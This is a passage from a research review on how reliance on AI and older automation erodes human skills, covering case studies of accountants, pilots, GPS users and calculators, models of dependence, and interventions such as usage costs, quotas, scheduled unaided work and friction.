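*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm whose accountants relied on a program that carried out a particular process automatically. The loss of skill became apparent when the firm replaced the program with a less automated one, and neither the accountants nor the firm as a whole could carry out the process. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), which appears to cover the same case, identifies the process as accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery that a business keeps for years. According to Lenharo, the program was not an AI system, and the accountants had used it for more than a decade.

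The accounting case is the strongest evidence of lost ability among these cases. The accountants needed to do the work and still couldn't, so inattention alone doesn't explain the failure. But deskilling may not explain all of it either. Staff change over a decade, and anyone who arrived after the software may never have learned the process. Lenharo reports, however, that the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, which suggests that at least some of them once knew. Having to learn a new program could also have caused some of the trouble.

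Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss as a vicious circle. As people rely on software more, they become complacent. They pay less attention to what it is doing, put less effort into keeping up their own knowledge and check its results less carefully. Their skill then fades, which makes them depend on the software even more. One accountant said that with automation "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things".

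The circle resembles Huang and Vishnoi's feedback loop but doesn't require anyone to compare scores. The accountants could keep relying on their software simply because it caused no trouble, without finding out how well they would do alone. This may be more realistic for routine office work, where few people test themselves against a program that already does the job. So workers and their managers may not notice the loss until the software changes.

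Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied a single firm, chosen because it had already lost skill, so the case can't show how common such losses are. They checked their explanation with other professional accountants, which can establish that people in the trade recognise the story but doesn't test whether each step causes the next. The case is also a poor guide to timing, because a decade of near-total automation differs greatly from three months of using AI on alternate days.

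### How outages can serve as a natural test

Firms rarely give up useful software, but AI systems sometimes stop working. An outage can serve as a natural experiment because nobody chooses when it happens. The customers who get in touch during an outage should be much like those an hour earlier, and the staff have no time to prepare. Researchers can compare people's work during an outage with their own work before they had AI. They need to allow for changes over time, for example by looking at colleagues who haven't received the AI yet.

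The comparison with earlier work is essential because comparing outages only with normal days would introduce the same bias as in the Polish clinics' 2.9-point figure.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during text chats, which agents could use or ignore. With it, agents resolved about 15% more problems an hour on average, and the less skilled gained the most. When outages made the assistant unavailable, agents who had been using it still got through chats faster than they had before it was introduced. Those who had followed its suggestions closely kept more of the gain.

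These support agents seem to have learned from the AI, contrary to what the deskilling models predict. One likely reason is that the assistant had picked up patterns from the company's best agents, so each suggestion gave a weaker agent an example of a good reply. The AI-written cover letters helped people learning to write in much the same way. Doctors learn less from a box around a suspected polyp, because it shows them where to look in that case but not how to search. The Polish doctors also had far less left to learn than a new support agent.

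However, speed in ordinary chats is only part of the job. An agent who remembers a good answer to a common question may be no better at working out an unusual one. Outages also tend to be too short to include many rare or difficult problems, so they may not test the skills a firm would want in a long breakdown. The most experienced agents gained little speed from the assistant, and the quality of their work fell slightly even while it was running.

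### Telling lost skill from lost attention

How quickly people recover would help to distinguish inattention from lost knowledge. People who have just stopped paying attention should improve soon after learning that they can't rely on the AI, especially if mistakes have serious consequences, while people who have lost the knowledge will need to practise or retrain. The table gives the most likely explanation for each case and a test that could change this view.

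| Case | Most likely reading | A test that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Polish colonoscopists | Less careful searching, a busier winter, or both | Clinics without AI over the same months, with inspection times |
| Norwegian experienced colonoscopists | No large lasting loss | More doctors, including some who rely heavily on AI |
| Norwegian less experienced colonoscopists | Can't tell whether AI held back their learning | Similar doctors who never use AI |
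| Cancer specialists | Less checking, with lost skill possible but unmeasured | New unaided plans graded alongside old ones |
| Accountants | Lost knowledge, though some may never have had it | Records of who did the task before the software |
| Support agents | A gain in speed that lasts without AI | Unaided work on rare and difficult problems |

If a doctor does worse on days when the AI is off, whether she has lost skill or stopped concentrating matters to the hospital, though not to the patient she examines that day. Retraining would waste her time if she only needs to concentrate, and a reminder won't help if she has forgotten what to do.

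### What surveys can establish

Surveys are good for finding out how often people use AI, what they hand over to it and what they worry about. They can't establish whether people have lost skill, because people are poor judges of this, as the Turkish school trial and the cover-letter study both found. Self-reports can miss a real loss or suggest one that isn't there.

Lenharo cites a 2026 survey of American health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were concerned about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, told a conference that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable" (Tanner, 2026, *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*). People may feel uncomfortable because they can no longer do the work well, or just because they miss a useful tool.

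For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions when they had used AI at work. People with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about the task, while those with more confidence in themselves reported thinking more critically. This fits the complacency that Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe, but it may also be that people trust AI most on easy tasks, which need less thought anyway. Because the survey measured reported effort while using AI, at a single point in time, it can't show that anyone's ability to think critically has declined.

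Repeating a survey doesn't by itself show whether skills have eroded. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. The share using AI every day rose from 52% to 96%. Participants also answered four mathematical problems, and the share of correct answers ranged from 95% on the simplest to 48% on the hardest. This range reflects the difficulty of the problems, not a decline over time. Participants could use ChatGPT, so their answers don't measure unaided skill.

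The study is more useful as a warning about self-reports. On the hardest problem, participants' confidence in their answers exceeded their accuracy by about 35 points, so asking them only how well they were doing would have given far too favourable a picture. Because Hümmer and colleagues had no comparison group, they can't tell whether AI caused this overconfidence.

A loss of skill can also do less harm than people expect. Tanner reports that the surgeon Nabil Chehade told the same conference he once feared colleagues trained in keyhole surgery would be unable to deal with complications, many of which surgeons can now handle without opening the abdomen.

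## What aviation, navigation and calculators show over longer periods

The workplace studies of AI follow people for about three years at most, but older kinds of automation have been in use for much longer. Airline pilots have spent whole careers with computers that steer and navigate for them, many drivers have used satellite navigation for most of their driving lives, and schools have argued about calculators for half a century.

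### What airline pilots keep and what they lose

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, about 13,000 of them in aircraft with a flight computer that handles navigation. All had practised flying and navigating without these aids in training, but only two still practised with all the automatic aids off, and none practised navigating by radio beacon, the method the computer had replaced.

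| Task without the usual automation | Significant errors |
|---|---|
| Holding the assigned course on arrival, by hand | 1 of 48 |
| Holding the assigned altitude on arrival, by hand | 5 of 48 |
| Holding the assigned speed on arrival, by hand | 7 of 48 |
| Flying to a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Setting the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Identifying the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
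| Flying the published heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 |
| Holding altitude with a faulty altimeter | 12 of 16 |
| Staying clear of a stall with false airspeed readings | 15 of 16 |

The pilots mostly flew well by hand. On arrival, they did only slightly worse by hand than with the autopilot on, when they still made four speed errors and one altitude error. They had more trouble flying by hand in the busy minutes after an abandoned landing, when pilots in one of the two hand-flown conditions missed 12 of 32 speed targets.

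The pilots had much more trouble with the thinking that goes with flying by hand, such as keeping track of where the aircraft was and what came next. Only one pilot completed the navigation exercise without an error. To test how pilots handle faults, the researchers secretly disabled the system that warns of them. Almost everyone noticed that something was wrong, but many didn't check the other instruments. When the airspeed readings failed, 14 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning but only five added power, and half the pilots set off the warning at least four times.

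These results don't prove that automation eroded the pilots' skills, because the study had no comparison group and no record of how the same pilots had flown years before. The tasks also differed in difficulty. A total loss of airspeed readings might confuse even a pilot who had never used an autopilot, and the copilot had instructions not to point out problems, which a real copilot would do. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment that did test the same people twice. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots' hand control held up well, but their memory for procedures and their sense of the aircraft's position had deteriorated significantly.

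The 747 pilots still remembered how to operate the old navigation equipment, but they made mistakes when they stopped consulting the chart. Those who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). As with the Polish colonoscopists, some of the apparent loss of skill may therefore be a lost habit of paying attention. With only 16 pilots, the study can't show whether years of mind-wandering had weakened their skills or they were just distracted that day.

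### Why experience doesn't protect a pilot's touch

Pilots fly less precisely by hand without practice. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an instrument approach by hand. Long-haul pilots kept to the ideal path less closely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying hours or the time since flight school. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) also found that pilots with more recent practice flew better by hand. *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) found that practice and training mattered among 57 Airbus pilots.

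This is compatible with the results for the 747 pilots, because Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude. A pilot can become much less precise without making an error that large.

The importance of recent practice also fits the simple law of learning and forgetting. But long-haul pilots use automation heavily and make only a few flights a month, so they have fewer chances to land an aircraft. The comparison therefore shows the effect of too little practice, which automation only partly explains.

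In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres without automation. They performed below the standard for an airline pilot's licence, although they rated their own skills highly. That standard is a rough substitute for the missing record of earlier performance, because pilots who held the licence must once have met it. However, people prepare for a licence test, so some might have failed a surprise test a month after passing.

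Pilots may also avoid practice for reasons unrelated to the autopilot's quality. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that some don't fly by hand because they fear setting off alerts in the airline's flight-monitoring system. None of the models of reliance includes this fear. A worker may hand over a task she could do well because her employer will notice her small mistakes but not her loss of practice.

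### Satellite navigation and the problem of reverse causation

*Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) tested 50 regular drivers aged 19 to 35 on two virtual mazes surrounded by landmarks. Drivers who had spent more hours using GPS noticed fewer landmarks and drew poorer maps of the maze afterwards. The correlations were weak, at around 0.2, and only five of the eleven measures showed a clear relationship.

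About three years later, 13 of the drivers took the tests again. Those who had used satellite navigation more in the meantime declined more steeply at drawing maps (a correlation of −0.52) and at learning from their mistakes in one of the mazes (−0.68). Eight of the eleven measures showed no clear relationship with hours of use. Dahmani and Bohbot warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few people.

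People who are bad at finding their way may use satellite navigation more, which would produce the same correlation even if the device did no harm. *How is GPS used?* sets out the dispute between these explanations. Dahmani and Bohbot argue against reverse causation because heavy users did not rate their own sense of direction any lower. But these ratings were a poor guide to ability in the same study. They were unrelated to performance in one maze, and in the other, people who rated themselves highly learned faster but did worse on the spatial memory test. People could therefore use the device more because they navigate poorly, without realising that they do.

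Researchers can reduce this problem by deciding who uses the device. Fajnerová, Greguš and colleagues (2018), in *Could Prolonged Usage of GPS Navigation Implemented in Augmented Reality Smart Glasses*, gave 17 people glasses that displayed directions and asked them to use the glasses for at least three hours a week for three months. Another 16 people walked without satellite navigation. The glasses had no significant effect on how well people later found their way around a virtual city without help. This result is only mildly reassuring, because the researchers assigned people to groups partly by their willingness to wear the glasses, and the users averaged 33 hours of navigation in total, far less than years of daily driving would involve.

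Miola, Muffato and colleagues, in *GPS use and navigation ability*, combined 81 results from 18 studies. People who used satellite navigation more knew slightly less about their surroundings (a correlation of −0.18) and rated their sense of direction somewhat lower (−0.25). Satellite navigation use had no clear relationship with the ability to find a route, but most of the route-finding experiments tested people while they were using the device, so they measured assisted performance. Only two of the 23 studies in the wider review, by Dahmani and Bohbot and by Fajnerová and colleagues, followed people over time. Dolan (2024), in *Playing video games linked to enhanced wayfinding abilities*, reports on another study that found no link between reliance on satellite navigation and wayfinding ability.

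There is stronger evidence that people learn less about a place when a device guides them through it than that they become worse at navigating in general. A driver who follows a device's directions around a city for a year may not learn its layout, but she might still learn it at a normal speed once she turns the device off.

### Calculators in school mathematics

Calculators are the most encouraging case. In *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education*, Hembree and Dessart (1986) combined 79 research reports. Average students who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching became better at pencil-and-paper mathematics in every grade except the fourth, where sustained use seemed to hold back their basic skills. Fourth-graders, who are about nine or ten, are still learning to multiply and divide large numbers by hand, so the calculator may have replaced practice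 they needed. The fourth-grade result could also be due to chance, since it was the only exception among so many grades.

Ellington (2003) later combined 54 studies. Students' skills improved when calculators were part of both lessons and tests. When students had calculators in lessons but not in tests, the results were mixed, but the calculators did no harm overall. Only the second result is relevant to skill erosion, because it measures what students can do without a calculator.

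Teachers still taught these students arithmetic, and the students had to work out which calculation to do before they could use a calculator. The Turkish students with an ordinary chatbot could leave that step to the chatbot too. The calculator studies therefore suggest that a tool can take over part of a task without much harm if people keep practising the rest. They do not cover adults who have rarely done arithmetic by hand in thirty years.

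### How fast unused skills fade and return

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), by Tatel and Ackerman, combines 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve movement. People who stopped using a skill lost half their gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half their gains in speed after about 13 months. Skills that depend more on thinking probably fade faster. Performance fell by 1.15 standard deviations on mental tasks and 0.75 on physical ones in a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, as reported in Tatel's *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (2023).

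The 1998 analysis appears to be the source of Krakauer's half-lives for unused skills. About half of its results came from gaps in practice of a week or less, and only 2% from gaps of more than a year. In Tatel's collection, nearly half of the gaps in the main analysis were also a week or shorter. Using these figures to forecast a worker's skills over ten years therefore means extrapolating from very little data. Many participants had also learned the skill only for the study, so experienced workers might retain more.

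People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. Tatel describes an early experiment by the psychologist Edgar Swift, who taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for just over two years and then retrained for 11 days. Others tried the same with juggling, and one of the typists tested himself again after 25 and 50 years. Like Swift, they had lost some of their skill but regained it faster than they had acquired it. These experimenters mostly tested themselves or a few colleagues, so their results are good evidence that relearning is faster, but much weaker evidence of how much faster.

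Most of the models of skill erosion leave out faster relearning because they describe a person's skill with a single number, so a lapsed expert and a beginner with the same score learn at the same speed. In Caosun and Aral's model, a worker who gives up AI takes about 2.3 years to regain half of her lost skill. If her relearning sped up by as much as Swift's 11 days suggest, she would need only about six months (this report's calculation, meant only as an illustration). Park and colleagues' claim that a society would need centuries to recover looks even less plausible for people who once had the skills. Faster relearning would also make it easier for a group to escape lock-in in Lambiotte's model.

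None of this helps people who never learned the skill, and once the last experts retire, there may be nobody to teach them. The models' pessimistic predictions about recovery are therefore more convincing for people who never learned a skill than for people who lost one. They are also more convincing for a profession over a generation than for one person over a few years.

Fast relearning is also little use in an emergency, the case Bainbridge worried about, because a pilot with false airspeed readings can't take 11 days to retrain. Tatel points out that many studies average scores over several attempts, during which people are already relearning, so they understate how badly the first attempt goes. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, notes that soldiers must stay ready for some tasks they may never perform for real.

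### Where the comparison with general-purpose AI breaks down

Autopilots, satellite navigation and calculators each take over a narrow set of tasks, and the user decides what to do with the result. A general-purpose AI system can choose the method, do the work and check it. An analyst who uses one could therefore stop practising every part of her job, including the judgment she would need to supervise the system. Evidence from the older tools may understate this risk.

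Errors are also harder to notice in AI output. A calculator gives the right answer unless the user presses the wrong key, and a driver can see when the road ahead is closed. An AI system can produce a plausible report with a mistake that only an expert would spot, so people who lose their skill also become worse at knowing when they need it. The nearest parallel is the pilots who followed a faulty altimeter, though they had other instruments to compare it with.

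Pilots also learn to fly by hand before an airline lets them rely on automation, and they are tested regularly afterward. Many office workers now start using AI while they are still learning the job, and nobody tests them without it. The pilots' well-preserved hand control is therefore a poor guide to how a new analyst will fare. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold even for future pilots if they get less initial training.

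In other ways, the comparison may be too pessimistic. Unlike an autopilot, an AI system can explain its work, set exercises and give feedback, and the customer-support agents kept some of their gains when their AI assistant went down. AI is also improving much faster than autopilots did. Some of the skills people lose may be ones they no longer need, as with the radio navigation that none of the 747 pilots had practised.

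## Changing how assistance is given

People can keep using AI without losing their skills if a measure gets them to hand over less of their work or gets the AI to leave more of it to them. Huang and Vishnoi work out how three such measures would move the tipping line, the boundary above which learners end up dependent.

### Moving the tipping line

The most general measure is a perceived cost on using AI, written λ. It could represent a delay, a fee or the user's own concern for her future skill. The cost enters the equation for reliance:

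dp/dt = kp(1−p)[(1−S)² − (1−A)² − λ]

A learner now hands over more work only if the AI's advantage is larger than the cost. She responds as if the AI had a lower skill Â, where

(1−Â)² = (1−A)² + λ

Ruth, the trainee who slid into dependence, started at a skill of 0.4 and a reliance of 0.3, with A = 0.5, k = 3 and Δ = 2. A cost of 0.11 raises the AI's squared error in her eyes from 0.25 to 0.36, so the AI looks like one with a skill of 0.4. The tipping line at her skill rises from about 0.24 to 0.43, which puts her safely below it. After six units of time she has a skill of about 0.69 and hands over 4% of her work, compared with 0.29 and 78% without the cost. Her work is very slightly worse at first, but within one unit of time it is better than it would have been. A cost of about 0.04 would have been just enough to save her. (The figures for these examples are new calculations from the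 equations.)

A less skilled learner gets less protection. At a skill of 0.2, the cost of 0.11 raises the highest safe reliance from 0.07 to only about 0.17. These results count only the quality of the work, so they leave out the time people lose if the cost is a real delay.

The next measure suits schools. A teacher detects AI-written work with probability q and marks it down, so that its error becomes 1−A instead of the smaller (1−A)². On average, the AI's error is then

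(1−q)(1−A)² + q(1−A)

With A = 0.5, this reaches 0.36 when q is 0.44, so catching 44% of AI work has the same effect on Ruth as the perceived cost. But the penalty shrinks as the AI improves. To make an AI at 0.6 look like one at 0.4, the teacher would have to catch 83% of its work, and above 0.64 even perfect detection would not be enough. A school could set a harsher penalty, but the model leaves out false accusations, which make honest work less attractive. In Contractor and Reyes' trial, detection software classified as AI-generated 86% of the text from students who had the AI do their work and 6.6% of the text from students who were not allowed to use AI, though some of the students in the second group may have broken the rule.

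Huang and Vishnoi also consider people who cut back on AI faster than usual when they outperform it. This doesn't help Ruth, because she never becomes as good as the AI. It helps the expert with a skill of 0.8 whose employer had raised her reliance to 0.7. If she cuts back twice as fast, the tipping line at her skill rises from 0.62 to about 0.76, and she recovers. Telling people to quickly drop an AI they outperform is therefore good advice for experts, but novices need a cost or a limit.

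### Charging for help

The logic-puzzle study *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* comes close to testing a perceived cost. Its 124 participants had to put six objects in the right order, first alone, then under one of three conditions, and then alone again. Each puzzle they solved earned one point, worth 15 cents. In the middle phase, one group had no AI, a second could pay 0.1 points to learn the position of one object, and a third could pay 0.18 points, about one cent more, for the same help.

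| Help in the middle phase | Average requests | Gain in unaided speed (correct objects a minute) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.95 |
| 0.18 points a request | 3.33 | 1.66 |
| 0.1 points a request | 6.67 | 1.32 |

The order matches the model's prediction, but the evidence is weak. The difference in requests passes only a lenient statistical test, as does the difference in gains between people with cheap help and people with none. In the last phase, all three groups were equally accurate, but people whose help had been cheap took 112 seconds per puzzle, while those whose help had cost more took 87.

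### What a limit on reliance must achieve

An employer or a school could also set a maximum share, c, of their work that people may hand over to AI. Huang and Vishnoi don't analyse such a limit, so the following derivation from their equations is this report's own.

Suppose a learner always relies on AI as much as the limit allows. Her skill then moves towards

(1−c)/(1−c+Δc)

If this is higher than the AI's skill, she overtakes the AI, starts taking work back and goes on to full skill. If it is lower, she stays at the limit with reduced skill. Setting the expression equal to A and solving for c gives the dividing point:

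c = (1−A)/(1−A+ΔA)

This equals the level of reliance at the saddle point. Limiting reliance to below that level removes the dependent outcome for everyone who starts with any skill. The table uses the rearranged formula to show how much work people would have to do unaided.

| AI skill (A) | Δ = 0.1 | Δ = 0.5 | Δ = 1 | Δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 0.7 | 19% | 54% | 70% | 82% |
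| 0.9 | 47% | 82% | 90% | 95% |

For an AI at 0.5, reliance has to stay below 0.33 if people forget twice as fast as they learn (Δ = 2), but only below 0.91 if they forget a tenth as fast (Δ = 0.1). A rule that people do 20% of their work unaided is therefore enough only for skills forgotten slowly enough that Δ is below 0.25. When Δ is 2, someone who hands over the other 80% ends up with a skill of only 0.11. In the simulation of 20% unaided work from *The enrichment paradox*, people also kept some skill but lost most of what they started with.

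As the AI gets better, the rule needed to prevent dependence comes close to a ban. If the AI is better than any human could become, no limit on its use will make people better than it. A quota can still preserve some skill, but the unaided work will always be worse than the AI's. The employer would have to accept this worse work to have people who can supervise the system or take over from it.

The formula treats every task alike, which probably makes limits look more burdensome than they need to be. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* reports that in the chess trial, help with very easy or very hard problems made little difference to learning. Limiting help only on problems that are difficult but within the person's reach might therefore preserve most of the learning. A chess app can identify those positions, but an office manager would find it much harder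 to tell which reports or contracts are at that level.

The players with a help button showed that self-restraint is a poor substitute for a limit. Limits may also be less unpopular than employers fear, since many of these players said using the button made training feel less rewarding.

### Scheduling unaided work

A planned outage sets a quota of unaided work that nobody has to police. If the AI is unavailable for a fifth of working time and people hand over everything else, their reliance is 0.8, so in the model the outage is equivalent to a rule requiring 20% unaided work. An outage also removes the temptation to use the AI, but only if people can't open another AI system on their phones. In Fudenberg and Levine's model, that temptation makes it harder to work alone even for people who resist it.

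The model includes only the average amount of practice, but the gaps between sessions matter too. With Krakauer's half-life of 48 days for unused cognitive skills, someone who works without AI one day a week would lose about 8% of the skill she could eventually lose through disuse before her next session six days later. If she instead worked without AI for one month in every five, she would lose about 83% of it over the four-month gap (both figures are new calculations) and would be badly prepared if the AI failed at the end of that gap. Short, frequent sessions are therefore better for people who have to take over when the AI fails.

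Two of the colonoscopy studies involved something like such a schedule, although neither was designed to test one. Doctors' unaided detection fell in the Polish study but not in the Yokohama one. If the Polish doctors had stopped searching carefully because they were used to the AI, more unaided days might not have helped unless somebody also told them what they were missing.

People who choose which tasks to do without AI will probably choose the easy ones, which meets the quota without exercising the skill. An employer could instead pick tasks at random, or pick difficult ones that the person can still manage.

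### Attempting the task first

Another approach lets people use AI as much as they like, but only after they have tried the task themselves. They still practice working out where to begin, and they have their own answer to compare with the AI's. In the logic-puzzle study, people who spent more of their time working alone before asking for help gained more skill, while the number of requests they made was unrelated to their gains. However, participants chose how long to wait, so persistence may explain both the longer waits and the larger gains.

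Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, randomly assigned when people could use a chatbot. The 393 participants had either 10 or 30 minutes to read a set of conflicting documents and write an essay justifying a decision. They could use the chatbot in the first third of that time, in the last third, throughout or not at all. With 30 minutes, those who started without the chatbot wrote better essays, and those who had it from the start remembered less of the documents. With 10 minutes, those who had it from the start wrote better essays.

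An attempt-first rule may therefore reduce the quality of work under tight deadlines, which is when people will most want to break it. The trial is only indirect evidence about skill, because nobody had to write a second essay alone, though the recall results suggest that people who started with the chatbot took in less.

Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, expected a similar rule to help, but students scored lower with it than with unrestricted AI access. They gave 334 university students in Berlin 25 minutes to study part of an economics textbook. On a test without AI, students who could use an AI tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than students with only the text. Those who had to read for ten minutes before using the tutor scored 0.13 standard deviations higher than the text-only group, a difference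 that could be due to chance. The difference between the two AI groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.066).

The delayed group sent a burst of questions as soon as the tutor appeared, while the others gradually worked it into their reading. The delayed group also had ten minutes less with a tutor that seems to have been useful. Unlike attempting a problem, reading a chapter doesn't require students to produce an answer or discover what they can't do. The Berlin result is a good reason not to make students wait just for the sake of waiting, but it provides little evidence about making them try a problem first.

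Professionals can also commit to a judgment before they see the AI's. According to a review of earlier research in *AI Watchdog* (2026), this is more reliable than explanations at reducing people's tendency to accept wrong advice. But the review also cites a 373-person experiment on assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three measures of this type did not reduce this tendency. They worked least well for people who don't enjoy thinking hard. These experiments measured how well people used the AI's advice and did not test what they could later do without it.

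### Adding friction

Designers can also add friction, which means making AI slightly harder to use. Aouad and colleagues recommend this so that users keep making the effort that builds skill, but their model implies that it can also lower output. In the invented example of novices and experts, friction that reduced the AI's contribution from 10 to 4 would raise average output if the skill fades fast, but lower it if the skill fades slowly.

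Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, tested a form of friction that ends once people have done some thinking. They asked 398 people to write an essay about the four-day working week. Some used an ordinary chatbot. Others started with one that guided them but did not write text until their draft contained a position and an argument for it. Everyone then judged, without AI, whether eight short passages correctly used the sources from the essay task.

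| | No AI | Ordinary chatbot | Unlocked by own argument | Unlocked by the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes writing | 22.6 | 23.3 | 28.0 | 27.6 |
| Minutes judging passages | 21.0 | 22.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Share of essay copied from the AI | – | 47% | 27% | 25% |

People who had to make an argument first spent almost five minutes longer on the essay but made up that time in the second task. They reported more effort than people with the ordinary chatbot, but no more frustration or disruption. They judged the passages about as accurately as everyone else. When they noticed an error, they were better at saying what kind it was (90% against 78% with the ordinary chatbot), but they were not clearly better at finding and identifying errors overall. The trial shows that this extra step can change how people work without slowing them down overall, but it offers little evidence that they became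 more skilled.

The study also doesn't show whether it is better to ask people for an argument or just to make them wait. In the last group, the chatbot could write text only after a delay, whatever the user had written by then. Each delay was matched to that of someone in the group asked for an argument. The two groups copied about equally little. But Su and colleagues recruited the last group later, and 34 of its 94 members finished before getting the feature, some because of a software fault.

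Other designs are more obviously inconvenient. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, had 24 people try six of them on short writing tasks. One required a prompt of at least 20 words and limited the reply to half the prompt's length. Another made users draft their own answer before seeing the AI's. A third blurred the reply unless they held down four keys at once. All six designs increased workload and the time people took, and made people feel that the writing was more their own, but only some improved their memory of it. Friction helped when people put the extra effort into the task, but got in the way when they had to put it into meeting the software's requirements.

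People also find ways around friction. Chen and Gero's first minimum prompt length was easy to get past, so they added a check for repeated sentences. They also disabled copying in the design that showed replies for only 15 seconds at a time. Su and colleagues blocked copying between their essay page and other windows to keep participants from turning to another chatbot. Few employers could do that, and a worker who finds the office AI annoying may use a different one.

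### Hints and study modes

Hints leave the final step to the learner, so she still practises when she asks for help. In the models, this is like lowering her reliance without reducing how often she uses the AI. Contractor and Reyes reviewed six experiments that steered some learners to use the same AI tool more actively. Four of the experiments raised later test scores, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. They used a tutor that withheld answers, a fixed sequence of prompts, compulsory note-taking and written advice, respectively. In the other two experiments, a different set of advice stopped some students from pasting in questions but did not improve their exam results, and a specially designed tutor did no better than ordinary ChatGPT.

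These experiments compare guided use with unguided use, so a gain may mean only that guidance removed some of the harm. In the Turkish school trial, for example, students with the guided tutor performed at the same level as those with only books.

AI companies have built similar guidance into their products. In July 2025, OpenAI introduced a study mode for ChatGPT that asks guiding questions instead of just giving the answer, according to Campus Technology's *New ChatGPT Study Mode Guides Students Through Questions* (2025). Study mode began as written instructions to the existing model, and OpenAI warned that this could make it behave inconsistently. Anthropic's Claude has a similar Learning Mode, according to The Decoder, and Google's Gemini has one called Guided Learning, which Su and colleagues used for their guiding chatbot.

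OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports a randomised trial with more than 300 college students preparing for two exams. Students with study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics than students who used web search and YouTube. Scores showed no clear difference in neuroscience, where technical problems cut into some students' study time. OpenAI concluded that the field needs better ways to measure learning and began developing its own. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* calls the results mixed and is sceptical of a company that invents a new measure to show that its product works.

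A more basic problem is that nobody in the trial used ordinary ChatGPT. Contractor and Reyes' students also learned more with an ordinary chatbot than without one, so the gain in microeconomics may have come from having any AI at all. To test the effect of the guiding questions, OpenAI would need to compare study mode with ordinary ChatGPT, preferably over a whole course.

Study mode can help only the people who use it. OpenAI reports that engagement varied even among students it had assigned to the mode, and gives no figure for how many ordinary users turn it on. Tom's Guide's *New ChatGPT Study Mode promises to revolutionize how we learn* notes that users can turn it off mid-conversation. A student who gets stuck is therefore one click away from the answer, like the chess players who could press a button for help.

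Having the chatbot guide people by default might work better. In Su and colleagues' trial, 98 people unlocked the chatbot's ability to write text for them, but only 46 then asked it to. The rest may have stayed with the guiding version because it was already open, or because they had written enough by then not to need more help. Participants were also paid and had no deadline, so students with an essay due the next morning might be quicker to switch.

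## Rules for employers, professions and schools

Practising without AI takes time, and the unaided work is often worse than the AI's. Most organisations cannot preserve every skill that AI takes over, so they have to choose which ones to keep.

### Which skills are worth keeping

It pays to keep people in practice if

F × V > C

F is the chance that people will have to take over from the AI in a given year. V is how much more loss people who have stayed in practice would then prevent than people who haven't. C is the value of the output people give up each year to stay in practice.

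The table applies this test to two cases with invented numbers. In the first, a hospital uses AI to read emergency head scans, and its ten radiologists regularly read old scans without it. In the second, an office uses AI to write template letters, and a clerk spends two hours a week writing some herself.

| | Emergency scans | Template letters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of having to take over (F) | 20% | 100% |
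| Loss that practice would prevent (V) | $5,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Expected saving (F × V) | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Yearly cost of practice (C) | $300,000 | $4,000 |

The office's AI is certain to fail during the year, but late letters do so little harm that practising without it isn't worth the clerk's time. The hospital's AI may go years without failing, but practice there is still worthwhile if the yearly chance of failure is above 6%.

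V is the hardest number to estimate, and it is easy to overstate by counting all the harm an outage could do. If radiologists who are out of practice would still spot most bleeds, practice can prevent harm only from the bleeds they would miss. V is also small when people have time to relearn. An accounting firm that plans to change its software next year can retrain its staff first, whereas a pilot with false airspeed readings has to act at once.

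The hospital may not need to train everyone either. If three of its ten radiologists could cover an outage, practice would cost about $90,000 instead of $300,000.

*Managing the Human Fallback* has a more formal version of the test that includes the higher wages a firm must later pay more skilled workers. In its plotted example, another unit of skill is worth 1.28 to the firm as backup when AI fails, and building it reduces output by 0.37. The firm therefore builds skill until the extra wage for another unit reaches the difference, 0.91 (the three figures are new calculations). For society as a whole, that wage is a transfer from the firm to the worker, so a regulator could leave it out of the test and would then want more practice than the firm does.

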